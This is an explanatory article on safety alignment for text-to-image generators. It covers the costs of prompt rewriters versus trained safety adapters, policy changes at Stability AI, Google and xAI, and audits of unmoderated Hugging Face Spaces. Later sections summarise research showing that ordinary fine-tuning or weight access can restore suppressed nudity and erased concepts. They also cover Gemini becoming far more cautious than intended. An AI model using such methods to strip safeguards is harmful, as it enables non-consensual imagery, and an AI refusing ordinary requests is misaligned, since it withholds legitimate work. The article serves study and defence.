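AlignGuard's merged adapter adds no time to image generation. The adapter for Personalized Safety Alignment adds 0.11 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.56 seconds on SDXL, an increase of about 6% on each model.

A rewriter adds the work of a whole language model. Lin and colleagues timed six generators with and without PromptEnhancer, a rewriter that comes in two sizes. These are the average seconds per 512 by 512 picture:

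| Generator | No rewriter | 7-billion-parameter rewriter | 32-billion-parameter rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 0.67 | 8.18 | 33.95 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.88 | 8.53 | 34.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.70 | 10.36 | 35.91 |
| Z-Image | 9.69 | 19.00 | 43.74 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 13.38 | 22.09 | 47.33 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 14.45 | 21.97 | 47.77 |

The smaller rewriter adds between 7.5 and 9.3 seconds and the larger one about 33 or 34, regardless of the generator. The smaller one roughly doubles the wait on Z-Image and makes it 12 times as long on FLUX.2-klein, so rewriting lengthens the wait proportionally more when the generator is faster. PromptEnhancer is also a slow example, because it writes out its reasoning before the refined prompt. A rewriter that wrote only the refined prompt should take less time.

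A long delay can add little cost. Generating text for a single request leaves most of a modern chip idle, so a server can run a language model on many requests at once. Each user might wait eight seconds, but the service would pay for only a small part of that time.

Price lists give another estimate. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, OpenAI's launch prices for gpt-image-2 were $5 per million input text tokens and $10 per million output text tokens. At those prices, reading 500 tokens of instructions and request would cost $0.0025. Writing a 150-token refined prompt, about the average length in Lin and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, would add $0.0015, for a total of $0.004 per rewrite. By coincidence, running the 7-billion-parameter rewriter for one request at a time on a $2-an-hour GPU costs about the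 same.

A 1024 by 1024 picture from gpt-image-2 cost $0.006 at low quality, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high. The $0.004 rewrite would add about two thirds to the price of a low-quality picture but only 2% to the price of a high-quality one.

Long policies also cost money. A new rule that adds 50 tokens to the instructions adds $0.00025 to each request at list price, or $1 million a week for the 4 billion pictures a week that OpenAI reports. OpenAI's real cost would be far lower, partly because a server can reuse its processing of instructions that stay the same. Still, every rule in a rewriter's instructions adds some running cost, unlike a rule trained into the weights.

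Rewriters that check the finished picture are slower still. *EmoFeedback²* (2025) describes a system that refines prompts so that pictures convey a chosen emotion. On one Nvidia H20, it draws eight pictures in 11 seconds, then takes 9 seconds to evaluate them and refine the prompt. Each further round adds 20 seconds, so three rounds of pictures take 51 seconds.

For safety rewriters, the extra pictures may cost more than the extra text. SPOT averaged 1.78 attempts in its tests. At gpt-image-2's medium price, the 0.78 extra pictures would cost about $0.04, ten times as much as the single rewrite above. An ordinary service would presumably need fewer retries, since most of its requests are harmless, but their cost may still help explain why OpenAI chose a cheaper, less accurate rewriting set-up for DALL·E 3.

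### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose training costs $F$ once and a rewriter costs $r$ for each picture. If both produce equally good results, training has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{r}$$

pictures.

Lin and colleagues' figures allow an estimate, from computing time alone, of when training becomes cheaper than using a rewriter. If both use the same type of chip, its hourly price cancels out. Training Z-Image-Turbo took at most 128 GPU-hours, or 460,800 GPU-seconds. The smaller rewriter adds 7.65 seconds per picture, so training breaks even after about 60,000 pictures, or about 14,000 with the larger rewriter. If the server could run the smaller rewriter on 20 requests at once without slowing down, its break-even point would rise to about 1.2 million pictures.

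Bhatnagar calculates a similar figure for another alternative to training, drawing 16 pictures from the original generator and keeping the best. Compared with that, the trained generator makes up for 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning after about 134,000 prompts, which implies that it saves about 27 GPU-seconds per prompt. The trained generator was far better on prompts that specified where objects should be, such as one object to the left of another. On the rest, about four fifths of the total, the best of 16 pictures was about as good as one from the trained generator. Someone who rarely needs precise positions could therefore get similar quality without the training, but each picture would take about 16 times as much computing.

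Computing time is only part of $F$. The following illustrative calculation assumes that training costs $10,000, including pay for engineers and testers, and that rewriting costs $0.004 per picture. In the last row, training costs much more and rewriting much less, as might happen at a company with a very large generator and efficient servers.

| Service | Pictures a week | $F$ | $r$ | Pictures to break even | Time to break even |
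|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | $10,000 | $0.004 | 2.5 million | 4.8 years |
| Large | 4 billion | $10,000 | $0.004 | 2.5 million | 6 minutes |
| Large, with costs that favor rewriting | 4 billion | $1 million | $0.0002 | 5 billion | 9 days |

Each policy change that requires retraining adds another $F$, so whether retraining saves money depends on how many pictures the service generates between changes. If the small service changed its policy every month, it would generate about 43,000 pictures between changes, far fewer than the 2.5 million it needs to break even. Over a year, 12 rounds of retraining would cost $120,000, while rewriting every request would cost about $2,100. The large service could retrain every month and still save money, even under the assumptions in the last row.

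This overstates the extra cost of retraining, because new instructions for a rewriter need testing too. If $6,000 of the $10,000 pays for tests that either method would need after a policy change, retraining costs only $4,000 extra, and the break-even point falls to 1 million pictures. The small service would still need to go almost two years between policy changes for retraining to break even.

The small service should therefore usually use a rewriter. It may have no choice, since many small companies rent a generator through an interface that doesn't let them train it. A company generating billions of images can afford both methods, so it can choose based on quality, delay and how quickly it needs to change a rule.

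### Are prompt rules easier to change?

In principle, a developer can change a rewriter's rule by editing a sentence, while changing a trained rule takes new data and another training run. Three public episodes suggest that this difference is less dependable in practice.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on November 24, 2022. Before training it, the company filtered out sexual content by removing every image that a classifier gave more than a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. This also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. A prompt rewriter could not have fixed this, because the generator had never learned to draw people well. Stability AI raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further.

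Version 2.1 came out 13 days after 2.0, on December 7. According to its model card, the basic 512-pixel version was trained for another 220,000 steps from the 2.0 weights, which had taken 1.4 million steps, 850,000 of them at full resolution. The policy change required retraining, as the usual argument predicts, but the model didn't have to be retrained from scratch.

Google was much slower to change a rule that was probably easier to edit. In February 2024, its Gemini app drew racially diverse groups of people even when the request made this absurd, as with German soldiers from 1943. Google paused all pictures of people on February 22. The next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan blamed tuning that was meant to show a range of people but didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He wrote that the model had also become far more cautious than intended.

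Raghavan said the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models and that its image feature was built on top of a generator called Imagen 2. His account places the fault in the product built around the generator, not in the generator's basic training. He didn't say whether "tuning" meant written instructions, further training or both. Many observers suspected that Gemini was adding words about ethnicity to users' prompts, much as DALL·E 3's rewriter did, but he neither confirmed nor denied this in his explanation.

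A few days after the pause, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it on August 28, about six months after the pause, for paying subscribers using English. By then the feature had a new generator, Imagen 3. If an instruction caused the problem, Google could have deleted that instruction on the first day. But that would have brought back whatever default the instruction was meant to correct, and Google would still have needed to show that the replacement worked.

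In the third case, from 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI faced an outcry when people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. On January 9, Grok restricted image generation and editing on the social network X to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account there to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The company had changed its policy twice within a week, but didn't say which part of the system enforced the new rule. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month, they still got sexualized pictures of people in most of their attempts.

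Three cases are too few to show how long policy changes usually take, and these differ in much more than method. Stability AI was relaxing a rule, which users welcomed, while Google was fixing an embarrassing failure that had made news around the world. The fastest remedies, Google's pause and Grok's restriction to subscribers, didn't require a better rewriter or generator because they only limited what people could ask for or who could ask.

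The cases show that the time needed to edit a rule is a poor guide to the time needed to fix a problem. Editing a sentence in a rewriter's instructions is still easier than changing a training run. That advantage matters most when the developer knows what the new sentence should say and has a good way to check its effects.

### One generator with many policies

Another objection to trained policies is that a conventional safety adapter applies the same limits to every user, even though a medical illustrator may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want to block for a child. A rewriter could read each user's settings before editing the prompt.

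*Personalized Safety Alignment* tries to give the generator the same flexibility. A language model turns a short description of a user's limits into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes 16 KB to store. The generator's original weights stay frozen, and an added network learns to use the vector. Within the denoiser, existing layers calculate how each part of the picture should respond to the prompt. The adapter calculates a second response, to the user's vector, and the denoiser adds the two:

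$$Z' = A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{user}}$$

Training uses AlignGuard's preference loss and the same kind of paired safe and unsafe pictures, but when a user allows some kind of content, the unsafe picture becomes the preferred answer to the unsafe prompt. The dataset has 44,100 such preferences from 1,000 simulated users and covers ten categories. Personalization applies to seven of them, including violence, sexuality and self-harm. The other three (illegal activity, intellectual property and political content) are meant to have the same limits for everyone.

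Once the adapter is trained, changing a user's limits only requires a new vector. In the earlier notation, the generator becomes $p_{\theta'}(x \mid c, u)$, where $u$ is the user's vector. Training changes the weights, but each user's policy is then an input, much as it would be with a rewriter.

The adapter adjusted to different limits. On the dataset's test prompts, detectors flagged 58% of pictures from unmodified SDXL, 39% when the adapter used the most permissive of five profiles, and about 10% when it used the strictest. But the most permissive profile bans only non-consensual content, so the drop from 58% to 39% suggests that the adapter still suppresses some things a user with that profile would allow.

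The paper also compares the adapter with prompt rewriting. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt to suit the user's profile, and another language model judged the resulting pictures. To pass, a picture had to contain nothing the user banned and still show the allowed content the prompt requested.

| System, on SDXL | Passed, users from training | Passed, new users |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 19% | 19% |
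| Rewriter | 55% | 52% |
| AlignGuard with rewriter | 57% | 54% |
| Personalized Safety Alignment | 68% | 65% |

The rewriter often failed by removing sensitive content even for users who allowed it. The test used only one set of instructions, and better ones might have reduced this. AlignGuard, which appears in the paper under its earlier name, SafetyDPO, did much worse than in Liu and colleagues' tests. After it was retrained on the new dataset, 45% of SDXL's pictures on AlignGuard's own test prompts were still flagged, compared with 9% in the original AlignGuard paper. The personalized adapter's lead over AlignGuard may therefore be due as much to the retraining as to personalization.

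The method makes trained policies less rigid, but mostly within the range of rules the adapter has learned. On harmful concepts it hadn't trained on, 35% of its pictures still counted as unsafe, compared with 12% for familiar concepts and 86% for the unmodified generator. A developer who wanted to add a new kind of rule and couldn't accept that gap would need new preference pairs and another training run.

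The simulated users are another weakness. A language model inferred their limits from attributes such as age, religion and health, and real people are less predictable. The paper warns about stereotyping and recommends that services let users set their limits directly. Its results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 support that advice. Versions of the adapter that used only demographic attributes passed 38% of the time, those that used only explicit lists of banned and allowed categories passed 51%, and those that used both passed 64%.

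Flexibility also requires more testing. Seven categories that each user can ban or allow give 128 possible policies. A developer can create any of them with a new vector, but can't assume they all work just because five of them did.

### How long does it take to test an edit?

Someone can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but testing the change takes much longer. If testers check 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. At the average speed in Bhatnagar's study, drawing 3,000 pictures takes a little over an hour on one A100, and looking at each for ten seconds takes more than eight hours. A service that passes this test and draws 4 billion pictures a week could still produce several million failures a week.

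Random requests also tend to miss rare side effects. A tester checking a rule about diversity would naturally try requests for doctors and teachers, but the rule shouldn't have applied to the requests for a potato palace in DALL·E 3's tests or soldiers in Gemini. To catch such cases in advance, testers have to think of them or rerun a large store of past requests.

With a rewriter, this second kind of test can take much less work. The developer runs the old and new instructions on the same stored requests and compares the refined prompts. Where the text is identical, the frozen generator will produce the same range of pictures, so testers can skip those requests. With a selective rewriter such as SPOT, testers would need to review only a small share of ordinary requests. This works less well for a rewriter that expands every request, since almost all of its refined prompts may change slightly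 after an edit to the instructions.

A retrained generator has no equivalent shortcut, because its pictures can change for any prompt and the developer can find out how only by generating them. A developer that retrains for a small policy change therefore has to repeat its general quality tests as well as its safety tests.

A hosted service can try either kind of change on a small share of users first. If a problem appears after launch, it can quickly restore the old instructions or weights, provided it kept them. A developer that has published its weights can release a corrected version, but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

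## What protection remains when the weights are public?

When a developer publishes a generator's weights, a prompt rewriter or external filter works only if the person who downloads the weights chooses to run it. Limits trained into the weights apply by default, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, and even training for an innocent purpose can undo part of the protection.

### What comes with the download

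Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In the notation used earlier, a hosted service that combines both methods gives its users pictures from $p_{\theta'}(x \mid r(c))$, usually with an outer filter as well. A person with the weights can send the original prompt to the generator and get pictures from $p_{\theta'}(x \mid c)$.

Suppose a generator draws violative images for 20% of unsafe prompts. A rewriter lowers that to 5%, and a filter blocks 90% of the remaining violative images, so the service shows one for 0.5% of unsafe prompts. Someone who runs the generator alone gets the full 20%, which is 40 times the service's rate. If the developer had instead trained the generator itself down to 5%, every downloaded copy would start at that rate.

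Trained limits have this advantage only if they are part of the file that people use. Users can leave out a separately published LoRA, or a learned prompt vector like PromptSafe's, as easily as a rewriter. An adapter that the developer has merged into the weights, as AlignGuard allows, is harder to leave out.

### How Black Forest Labs prepared FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards on FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight image generators. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters. The four [klein] models have 4 to 9 billion and are faster and easier to run on a personal computer. All five can edit uploaded pictures as well as generate new ones, which matters for the two kinds of unlawful image the company concentrated on. These are non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude pictures of real people made without their consent,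 and child sexual abuse material.

The company first filtered several categories of nude and pornographic images from its training data, and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child abuse material. After the main training, it fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both for text prompts and for requests to alter an uploaded picture.

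The remaining safeguards depend on the cooperation of users and websites. According to Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2-dev*, anyone who uses the model must run filters or review its pictures by hand. The download includes filters for prompts and finished images, and the company says it may contact known users at random to check that they comply. It also looks for misuse after release and asks websites to remove offending material. The two 4-billion-parameter models have a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, that doesn't require filters.

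Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models at early, middle and final stages of development. The prompts included direct requests for forbidden pictures, disguised requests, and requests to alter photographs of clothed people. Human labellers judged the results. For intimate imagery, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. They also noted how a model avoided producing the requested picture, such as by ignoring the request or cropping the image, and the company used these notes to improve its safety training.

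Across the evaluations, which used about 3,800 prompts, Black Forest Labs reports that:

- its safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models;
- the five released models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance;
- the small [klein] models, which the company expects people to use most widely on their own computers, had the fewest.

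A separate final test of FLUX.2 [dev], with about 2,800 prompts, preceded the decision to release it.

### What the FLUX.2 test leaves open

Black Forest Labs commissioned these tests and published the results. Using an outside firm and human labellers makes the results more credible than a company's own automatic scores, but Black Forest Labs still chose what to report. Its chart shows failure rates relative to Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable model tested. A tenfold difference could mean 1% compared with 10%, or 5% compared with 50%, and these are very different risks when anyone can prompt the model as often as they like.

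The final models also had an advantage over their rivals in Cinder's tests, because Cinder's findings on earlier versions had guided their safety training. A different tester might have found a smaller gap.

A 77% reduction means that the earlier version had about 4.3 times as many vulnerabilities as the released one, and a 98% reduction means it had 50 times as many. The company had already filtered the training data for those earlier versions, so filtering left many vulnerabilities for fine-tuning to suppress. Much of FLUX.2's measured protection therefore depends on the fine-tuning.

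That would matter less if the fine-tuning were hard to reverse. Black Forest Labs says its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to later modification, including by LoRA. It expects removing FLUX.2's safeguards to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models, which is plausible, but it offers no measurements to support this. People do modify the model. Its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions.

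### Harmless training can undo safety training

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when someone fine-tunes a generator for an ordinary reason. They suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on cartoon pictures. Two of their three datasets, of Pokémon and Naruto characters, are so common that Hugging Face uses them in tutorials. They built the third from Danbooru, a site for anime-style drawings, to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They checked all the images by hand for overt nudity and made sure the captions contained no harmful words.

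They used two suppression methods, ESD and their own earlier method, SDD. In the table, "full" means they trained the generator's original weights, and "adapter" means they trained LoRAs instead. Modular LoRA is the paper's proposed remedy. The figures are the shares of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts, averaged over prompts that asked for nudity outright and prompts that only hinted at it.

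| Generator | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, adapter | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| SDD, full | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

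The first row is an important control. Fine-tuning the ordinary generator on these cartoons slightly reduced nudity, so it wasn't learning anything new about nudity from them. Fine-tuning the safety-trained generators on the same cartoons brought nudity back.

Some of the protection survived fine-tuning. The SDD adapter kept the rate about 53 percentage points below the ordinary generator's before fine-tuning and about 22 points below it on average afterwards, so roughly 40% of the protection remained. With the ESD adapter, about 65% remained. Another of the paper's tests used ESD to train the original weights, then trained an adapter on the Pokémon style. The share of unsafe pictures hardly changed, from 9.2% before the adapter was trained to 8.9% after. Fine-tuning often weakens suppression, but how much depends on the methods and the data.

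Even five training images weakened the safeguards early in fine-tuning. Larger sets eventually weakened them more, and by the end about 70% of the pictures from some versions of the SDD generator were unsafe.

Kim and colleagues saw something similar in FLUX.1 [dev], a newer generator and the predecessor of FLUX.2 [dev]. When prompts asked for a signature, 3% of its images contained one. After 2,000 training steps on the Pokémon set, 25% did, although none of the training pictures had signatures. After 1,500 steps, its pictures of people also tended to be more explicit, but the paper's main text gives examples rather than a rate. Black Forest Labs hadn't said what safety training FLUX.1 received, so we can't tell exactly what the fine-tuning undid.

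### Why the suppressed content returns first

Kim and colleagues sampled images from a generator every 200 steps while fine-tuning it to draw in a cartoon style. Nudity came back early, before the generator had learned the style. The researchers suggest that the weights first move back towards their original values, which worked well for many kinds of images, and only then adapt to the new images.

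The weights after safety training and ordinary fine-tuning are

$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

where $W_0$ is the original generator, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety adapter and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ is the adapter trained on cartoons. If the explanation is right, $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ should partly cancel $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$. Imagine a single weight that safety training lowers by 3. If fine-tuning then raises it by 2, because the original value suited ordinary drawing better, only a third of the safety change remains.

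In one of two experiments that support this, Kim and colleagues subtracted the cartoon adapter from the original generator instead of adding it. This partly suppressed nudity, even for prompts that asked for it, as we would expect if the adapter had learned the opposite of the safety training.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a generator on five pictures of sneakers while its safety adapter was attached. They then put the sneaker adapter on the original generator, and 62% of its pictures were harmful. When they trained the sneaker adapter without the safety adapter, the figure was 32%. The first sneaker adapter had apparently learned to counteract the safeguard as well as to draw sneakers.

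Modular LoRA follows from the same idea. The developer makes the safety training a separate adapter, users remove it while they fine-tune, and they reattach it afterwards:

$$W^\star = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W^\star_{\text{ft}}$$

The new adapter, $\Delta W^\star_{\text{ft}}$, was trained without the safeguard, so it has nothing to cancel. In the single-weight example, fine-tuning would leave the weight unchanged, and adding the safety adapter would then lower it by the full 3.

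The method worked very well for nudity but less well for a broader set of harmful content. On that broader set, a detector flagged 41% of the pictures with ESD before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards, still well below the 67% it flagged when the adapter was left attached.

Modular LoRA suits people who want to keep the safeguard, and companies that let customers fine-tune a generator without giving them its weights. It can't protect a public generator from someone who wants the forbidden pictures, because that person has to put the adapter back. The method makes the safeguard easier to preserve, but also as optional as a prompt rewriter. Kim and colleagues call Modular LoRA an intermediate solution.

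### Does suppression remove anything?

If a few harmless pictures can bring a concept back, the generator presumably never lost the ability to draw it. *Erased or Dormant* (2025) tested this more directly by using light fine-tuning to recover everyday objects that ESD and UCE had suppressed, and they returned with high visual fidelity. The paper concludes that such methods often change the generator's surface behavior without removing its underlying ability to draw the concept.

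*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests suppression with ordinary text prompts and other kinds of input. Suppression worked reliably against ordinary prompts, but when testers had access to the weights, the suppressed concept reappeared in over 90% of pictures in some tests. According to the paper, this is because current methods mostly break the link between a word and a picture.

Methods such as ESD train a generator to steer away from a concept when a prompt names it. That objective doesn't require the generator to lose the ability to produce unsafe pictures. Someone using a hosted service may never find another way to get those pictures, but someone with the weights has many more ways to try.

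### Defences built for public weights

A developer who wants suppression to survive fine-tuning has to publish weights from which the suppressed content is hard to relearn. Let $\theta'$ be the published weights and $T_k(\theta')$ the weights after someone else trains them for $k$ steps. The generator should draw ordinary pictures well with weights $\theta'$ and still be unable to draw the suppressed content with weights $T_k(\theta')$.

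*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an early attempt, IMMA (2023), which adjusts the weights before release so that unauthorized fine-tuning works poorly. This is harder than ordinary suppression because the developer must choose $\theta'$ once, without knowing what data someone will later fine-tune on or for how long. A defence that withstands 1,000 steps may fail after 5,000. It must also block only unauthorized fine-tuning, since many people choose open-weight models because they can fine-tune them.

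The newer *VisualErase* (2026) mainly addresses alternative prompts that recover a suppressed concept. It argues that training must redirect the drawing process itself, since a generator that has only stopped responding to certain words can still draw the concept by other routes. If the method removed those routes, fine-tuning might also have less to restore, but resistance to prompts is not evidence of resistance to further training.

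No defence of this kind can make relearning impossible, because anyone with enough pictures and computing power could in principle teach the generator the content from scratch. A developer can realistically aim to make relearning harder, so a good test would report how many extra training steps, pictures or GPU-hours it takes to restore the content, compared with an unprotected generator. Black Forest Labs' claim that its safeguards raise the barrier could be tested this way.

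### Removing the pictures before training

Filtering the training data could offer longer-lasting protection because it limits what the generator learns. The signatures in the FLUX.1 experiment could return because the generator had already learned to draw them. If it had never been trained on signatures, the Pokémon pictures could not have brought them back, and someone would have had to supply pictures of signatures.

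Training-data filters miss some images, and a generator can combine things it learned from lawful pictures into an unlawful one. Black Forest Labs mentions both risks. For example, a generator that has learned about bodies from medical pictures or classical painting, and about faces from portraits, may combine the two. Removing those pictures as well would make it worse at drawing people, as Stability AI discovered with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

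Stable Diffusion 2.1 still generated many unsafe images in Jing and colleagues' tests, despite its filtered training data. FLUX.2's training data was also filtered, but the model still needed extensive safety training. Black Forest Labs gives no comparison with an unfiltered version, so its results can't show how much the filtering helped or whether the protection from filtering would remain after fine-tuning.

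For a developer planning to publish weights, filtering and suppression therefore have different strengths. Suppression is precise and takes little compute, but later fine-tuning can sometimes undo it. Filtering leaves less for fine-tuning to recover, though it also affects harmless pictures and is hard to change after training.

### What people run on Hugging Face

Black Forest Labs says that normal moderation can nearly eliminate the vulnerabilities left in FLUX.2. This protection depends on whether the people who offer open-weight models to the public use any moderation. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated this for AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits technology platforms.

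They studied Spaces, small applications on Hugging Face that let visitors run a model in a web browser. On June 25, 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each task. A language model then read the source code of those that produced images or video, looking for checks on inputs or outputs. It found evidence of output moderation in 3% of the Spaces and input moderation in none.

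The figure covers only code written by each Space's author, so it excludes any safeguards in the weights or in outside services that the Space calls. The language model may also have misread some of the code. But even if the true share were several times higher, most of these popular tools would have no filter of their own.

A missing filter matters less if the generator itself refuses. The researchers therefore gave nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces the same short, undisguised request to undress the person in a picture, which was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone. Seven complied. One prompt per model is a very small test, but it was easy to pass because the researchers did not try to get past any safeguards.

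They then set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what visitors asked for. The Spaces recorded requests for a week and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which another AI model classified, with people checking a sample:

- 73% of the requests were sexual, or about 790;
- 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women;
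- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, concerned a minor.

Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognizable person such as a celebrity. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound, because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual content. But the error messages could have inflated the number. Someone whose request failed may have tried several wordings, which wouldn't have been removed as exact duplicates. People with ordinary editing needs may also have left sooner or used better-known tools. The experiment is good evidence that this demand exists on the platform, but weaker evidence of its share of all image editing there.

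The audit's 3% figure also suggests that Space authors seldom add a filter unless something makes them. It doesn't measure how many FLUX.2 users run the filters that Black Forest Labs' licence requires, because it covers many models, most of which presumably have no such licence.

### What could a host do?

Hugging Face's rules ban sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In an earlier Transformer article, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson said the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report any they found.

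On July 30, 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. According to her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, the company had reportedly acknowledged a gap in some developers' use of safeguards but said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan pictures across the whole platform. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain the technical limits and say who is responsible for preventing misuse: Hugging Face, the person who runs a Space, the model's developer or an outside provider.

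Besides scanning every picture, a host can test the tools themselves. In an August update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) project page, AI Forensics says it built a prototype that automatically checks whether an application can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. It ran the prototype on Hugging Face Spaces and found some that could. A host could use such a test to decide which Spaces need a filter, but would have to repeat it because authors can change a Space after it passes.

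A host has less influence over the weights once someone has downloaded them, because neither Hugging Face nor the original developer sees the prompts or the pictures. Removing a harmful adapter from a popular site still makes it harder to find, which may stop people who would use a free web page but wouldn't set up a generator at home.

### What the EU ban requires

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the EU's AI Act, which apply from December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, such as for some police work and safety testing.

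The ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the market or into service, in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce such material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photographs.

The second concerns general-purpose generators. It applies only if the system's design, training or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct observed or reported misuse. A provider can therefore offer a generator that is technically capable of drawing nudity if its safeguards are good enough.

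The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. The list includes weight-level alignment, prompt-level alignment and outer filters, and doesn't favor any of them. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also take into account foreseeable workarounds that don't involve significant technical modification.

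For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a significant modification, which the ban doesn't define. If running the weights without the supplied filter doesn't count, a provider can hardly rely on that filter alone and will need limits in the weights. There is a stronger case for counting fine-tuning as significant, but Kim and colleagues showed that a user can unintentionally weaken a safeguard by fine-tuning on a standard tutorial dataset. Adding an adapter that someone else has trained takes even less effort.

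The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act generally treats a model as one component of a system, which might also include a user interface. Someone who publishes only a weights file could argue that it isn't a system. But according to the introductory text, corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, including how its provider distributes it, such as through an open-source release. A company that can't recall old copies might still have to publish a corrected version or improve its filters, although the regulation doesn't state this explicitly.

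Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority, break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. Using a poorly protected generator for lawful pictures does not break it, and neither does producing a forbidden picture by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. For a private individual who makes such pictures for personal use, the main legal risk would therefore be criminal law, which the Act leaves in force.

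A Space's author may well count as a provider, since the author builds the tool and offers it to the public. An image editor with no filter, running a model that undresses people on a plain request, would be hard to defend under the second part of the ban. Hugging Face's position is less clear, because the ban's rules are written for providers and deployers and don't mention platforms that host other people's systems. Under the introductory text, though, providers who keep effective control over a system, for example through a platform or web interface, could be expected to offer ways to report and follow up misuse. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether Hugging Face is itself a provider of the Spaces it runs on its own computers.

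*Chapter II*, a page in an independent guide to the AI Act, gives the maximum fine for banned practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A large company has good reason to take that seriously, but an anonymous author of a free Space may be hard to find and have little money. Checks by the site that hosts the work may therefore be more effective than enforcement against individual authors.

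## Who can check what was done?

The EU ban requires safeguards that demonstrably work, so someone has to be able to check them. An auditor has to establish which rule was in force when the system generated an image, whether the system applied the rule to that image, and how often the rule fails.

One example is OpenAI's rule that DALL·E 3 should vary the people in a picture when the user hasn't described them. OpenAI could answer the first question by looking up the instructions ChatGPT was using that day, and the second by reading the refined prompt for that request. Answering the third takes hundreds or thousands of requests.

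| Approach | Question | Developer | User | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | Which rule? | Reads the stored instructions | Reads them if the developer publishes them | Same as the user |
| Prompt-level | Applied to this picture? | Compares the request with the refined prompt | Does the same if the service shows it | Does the same, but only for the tester's own requests |
| Prompt-level | How often does it fail? | Tests the rewriter, alone or with the generator | Can't tell from a few pictures | Tests the whole service |
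| Weight-level | Which rule? | Knows what the training aimed at | Relies on the developer's description | Same as the user |
| Weight-level | Applied to this picture? | Redraws it with the reference model | Can't tell | Redraws it if both sets of weights are public |
| Weight-level | How often does it fail? | Tests the generator | Can't tell from a few pictures | Tests the generator if its weights are public, otherwise the whole service |

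### What a refined prompt proves

A stored instruction proves what the developer told the rewriter to do, but not that the rewriter did it. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI gives the example of a request for two bank employees holding signs, where the rewriter might not follow the instruction to vary people's appearance.

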